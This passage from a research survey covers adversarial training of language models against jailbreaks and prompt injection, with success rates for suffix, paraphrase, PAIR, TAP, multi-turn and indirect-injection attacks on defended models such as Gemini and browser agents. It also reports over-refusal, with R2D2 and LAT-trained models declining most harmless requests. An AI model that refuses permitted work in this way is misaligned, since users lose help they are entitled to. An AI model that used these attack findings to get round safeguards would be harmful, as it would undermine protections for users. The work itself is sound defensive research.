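Training on paraphrases stopped nearly all paraphrases but left the model open to suffixes, and training on suffixes did the opposite. Image classifiers also tend to be most resistant to the attack they were trained on. CAT and LAT train on perturbations that nobody could type, and the resistance they produced carried over only partly to real text. A small region around a request's embeddings probably contains few of its paraphrases, which would explain why moving the region to a paraphrase helped so much. In another set of runs, using paraphrases in one batch in ten lowered the "any attack" rate from 75.0% to 22.5%. Adding GCG suffixes to MixAT lowered the rate further but made training take about eight times as long.

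Small differences in the table mean little, because a single request changes a rate by 2.5 percentage points and the attacks involve chance. Three repeats of the attacks on one CAT model gave "any attack" rates of 70%, 40% and 55%. Xhonneux and colleagues found the opposite order for PAIR, with success rates of 40% against R2D2 and 10% against CAT. MixAT's advantage is too large to explain this way, since three repeats against one MixAT model gave rates between 12.5% and 17.5%.

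R2D2 probably answered so few harmless requests because its training data consisted largely of harmful requests phrased as commands. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, the model refused even harmless commands but answered polite requests, including harmful ones. It had learned a surface feature of the training attacks, much like the image networks that inferred the correct label from FGSM noise.

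One-step training worked better than it often does for images. Xhonneux and colleagues replaced the ten gradient steps with a single step that used the full perturbation budget, and got similar robustness with a slightly larger loss of usefulness. They trained only a small set of added weights for a few hundred updates, which may have prevented the collapse seen in image classifiers. Fine-tuning without perturbations gave no robustness.

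Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) found in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* that training earlier language models on perturbed text made them more robust than training them on perturbed embeddings, but improved generalisation less.

### Do the attacks have to change during training?

*MixAT* directly compares frozen and renewed attacks. When the training attacks all came from the original model, the "any attack" rate rose from 12.5% to 25.0% on Zephyr-7B and from 25.0% to 52.5% on Llama3-8B. Renewing the attacks helped, as it does for images, although the Zephyr result depends on only five requests.

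Training on frozen attacks still protected the models much better than no defence, since the undefended models failed on 100% and 90% of requests. But in Rivas and Frank's census experiment, frozen noise was worse than no defence. MixAT's paraphrases do not depend on the current weights even in the normal version, so freezing probably affects mainly the embedding perturbations.

Another way to renew the attacks is to train an attacker alongside the model. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, used a single model for both roles. Each round of this self-play runs as follows:

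1. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request. It rewrites a harmful one to look innocent, or a harmless one to look suspicious.
2. The defender answers the rewritten request.
3. A separate judge model decides whether the request and the answer are harmful and whether the defender refused.
4. The defender earns rewards for safe answers, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The attacker earns the opposite rewards.
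5. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, updates the shared weights for both roles.

The harmless requests keep the defender from winning by refusing everything. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) also uses them, but trains two separate models in turn and freezes the attacker while the defender learns.

Liu and colleagues proved that if an idealised version of the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy, the defender answers every prompt safely. The defender can always earn zero by refusing, so its average reward at equilibrium is at least zero. If some prompt led to an unsafe answer, which has a negative reward, the attacker would gain by switching to that prompt. As with the min-max objective for images, nobody can guarantee that training reaches this equilibrium. The proof also counts an answer as safe if the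 judge model classifies it as safe, and it omits rewards that the actual training adds.

Self-play did better than training on fixed attacks, though not on every test. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B both ways, adding ordinary conversations to preserve its usefulness. On one large set of adversarial requests, the harmful-answer rate was 74.2% before training, 50.5% after training on fixed attacks and 37.2% after self-play. On a set of older jailbreaks, the two trained models were almost equal, at 10.4% and 10.6%. A model trained on fixed attacks soon resisted nearly all of its training attacks, but this resistance carried over less well to new tests.

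The attacker also benefits from a changing opponent. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks.

Liu and colleagues then tried attack methods not used in training. For the 14-billion-weight model, self-play halved PAIR's success rate, from 21.8% to 10.8%. An attack that spreads the request over several messages still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. The game has only one message per round, so this attack differs more from the training attacks than PAIR does.

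Self-play also avoided some excessive refusals. In tests on a Llama model, LAT nearly eliminated harmful answers but reduced the share of harmless requests the model answered from 92.4% to 0.4%. The self-play model answered 94.8% of harmless requests.

### Longer attacks, moved attacks and larger models

For suffix attacks, the number of tokens acts as a kind of budget. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, studied whether training on short suffixes protects against long ones. They analysed a simplified one-layer model that learns a linear relationship from *N* examples in its prompt, while an attacker adds *M* perturbed examples. Their limit on the model's error under attack contains the term

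$$\frac{N^2\, M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}$$

If the test attack becomes four times as long, the training attack only has to become twice as long to keep this term the same.

Experiments on five chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights support the idea. Training on 20-token GCG suffixes reduced the success of suffix attacks of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every setting. By contrast, the resistance of image networks barely extends beyond the training budget. These results are not strictly comparable, because a longer suffix adds more tokens without allowing a larger change to each one. Training was also faster with short suffixes, taking 13.8 hours for Vicuna-7B with 20 tokens and 20.4 hours with 50.

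Training on adversarial suffixes protected unevenly against attacks that don't use them. On Vicuna-7B, training with 20-token suffixes lowered PAIR's success rate from 84% to 42%, while training with 50-token suffixes lowered it to 55%. The 20-token training also lowered the success rate of another attack, which wraps the request in fiction, from 76% to zero.

Howe and colleagues found that resistance to GCG carried over well to a weaker suffix attack in models of every size they tested. Training on random tokens protected much less against GCG. It lowered GCG's success rate from above 95% to below 75% on small models and helped larger models less. This broadly matches the results for random noise on images.

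The models had trained with attacks at the end of the text, and attacks elsewhere were harder to resist. When Howe and colleagues inserted the attack 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their resistance, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted an attack at the beginning, even with 11.6 billion weights.

Larger models needed fewer attacked examples but more computation to reach a given level of robustness. At every size, doubling the computation for both training and attack favoured the attacker. This advantage shrank as the models grew, so Howe and colleagues think defenders could eventually gain the advantage.

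### Testing with old attacks and new ones

Testing a language model with attacks made for other models usually underestimates the danger, as it does for image classifiers. In *MixAT*'s tests, PAIR prompts made for the undefended Zephyr-7B worked on the CAT-trained version 15.0% of the time, compared with 55.0% for prompts made for the CAT-trained version itself. Prompts also transferred better from a model with the same type of training. Those from TAP, a similar attack, worked on a CAT-trained Llama3-8B 17.5% of the time if they were made for the undefended Zephyr and 47.5% if they were made for the CAT-trained one. Multi-step noise for images also transferred best between networks with the same type of training.

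Fixed tests can even rank defences in the wrong order. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares two training methods, ACT and BCT, against prompt injection. On GPT-OSS-20B, BCT did better against a fixed set of attacks, but when an attacker was trained on each defended model, BCT failed 57.4% of the time and ACT failed 37.0% of the time.

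*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a similar effect. Google's developers generated thousands of successful injections, paired them with safe answers and fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on them. They then tested it on 1,799 prompts with injections optimised against Gemini 2.0. The injections succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The table shows the results when the developers ran the attacks afresh on each model, trying to extract a passport number. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

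| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Training worked best against beam search, which produces random-looking tokens, and less well against the other two attacks, which use ordinary language. The developers think Gemini 2.5's greater general ability may have made it easier to attack with ordinary language. They also note that they would have overestimated its robustness if they had tested it only against the old attacks. Adding a warning to the prompt lowered TAP's success rate in the calendar test from 94.6% to 6.2%.

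However, recomputing an attack does not always make it stronger. When the developers tested eight other defences on Gemini 2.0, old attacks worked better than recomputed ones in 8 of 24 cases. They suspect the cause is an effect like gradient masking.

### Repeated training in deployed products

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes repeated adversarial training of an agent that operates a web browser. OpenAI trains an attacker model with reinforcement learning and lets it try each injection on a simulated copy of the agent. The attacker has access to the agent's reasoning, which outsiders do not, and revises the injection. OpenAI then trains updated agents on the successful attacks, and by December 2025 it had released one of these agents to all Atlas users. It published no success rates with this account and says prompt injection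 may never be fully solved.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Anthropic also trains Claude with reinforcement learning on injections in simulated web content, rewarding it for refusing them. Anthropic's test results have improved considerably. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* gives the attack success rates without safeguards as 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% for Opus 4.8 and 5.9% for Mythos Preview. With safeguards, the rate for Opus 4.8 was 0.5%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on the later Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test that allowed 15 attempts, the success rate was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. These models differ in much more than their adversarial training, so the figures do not show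 how much that training contributed.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) thinks such training has made injections much harder, but still advises against using these models where an injection could cause irreversible damage. He argues that even 6,000 failed attempts do not guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail.
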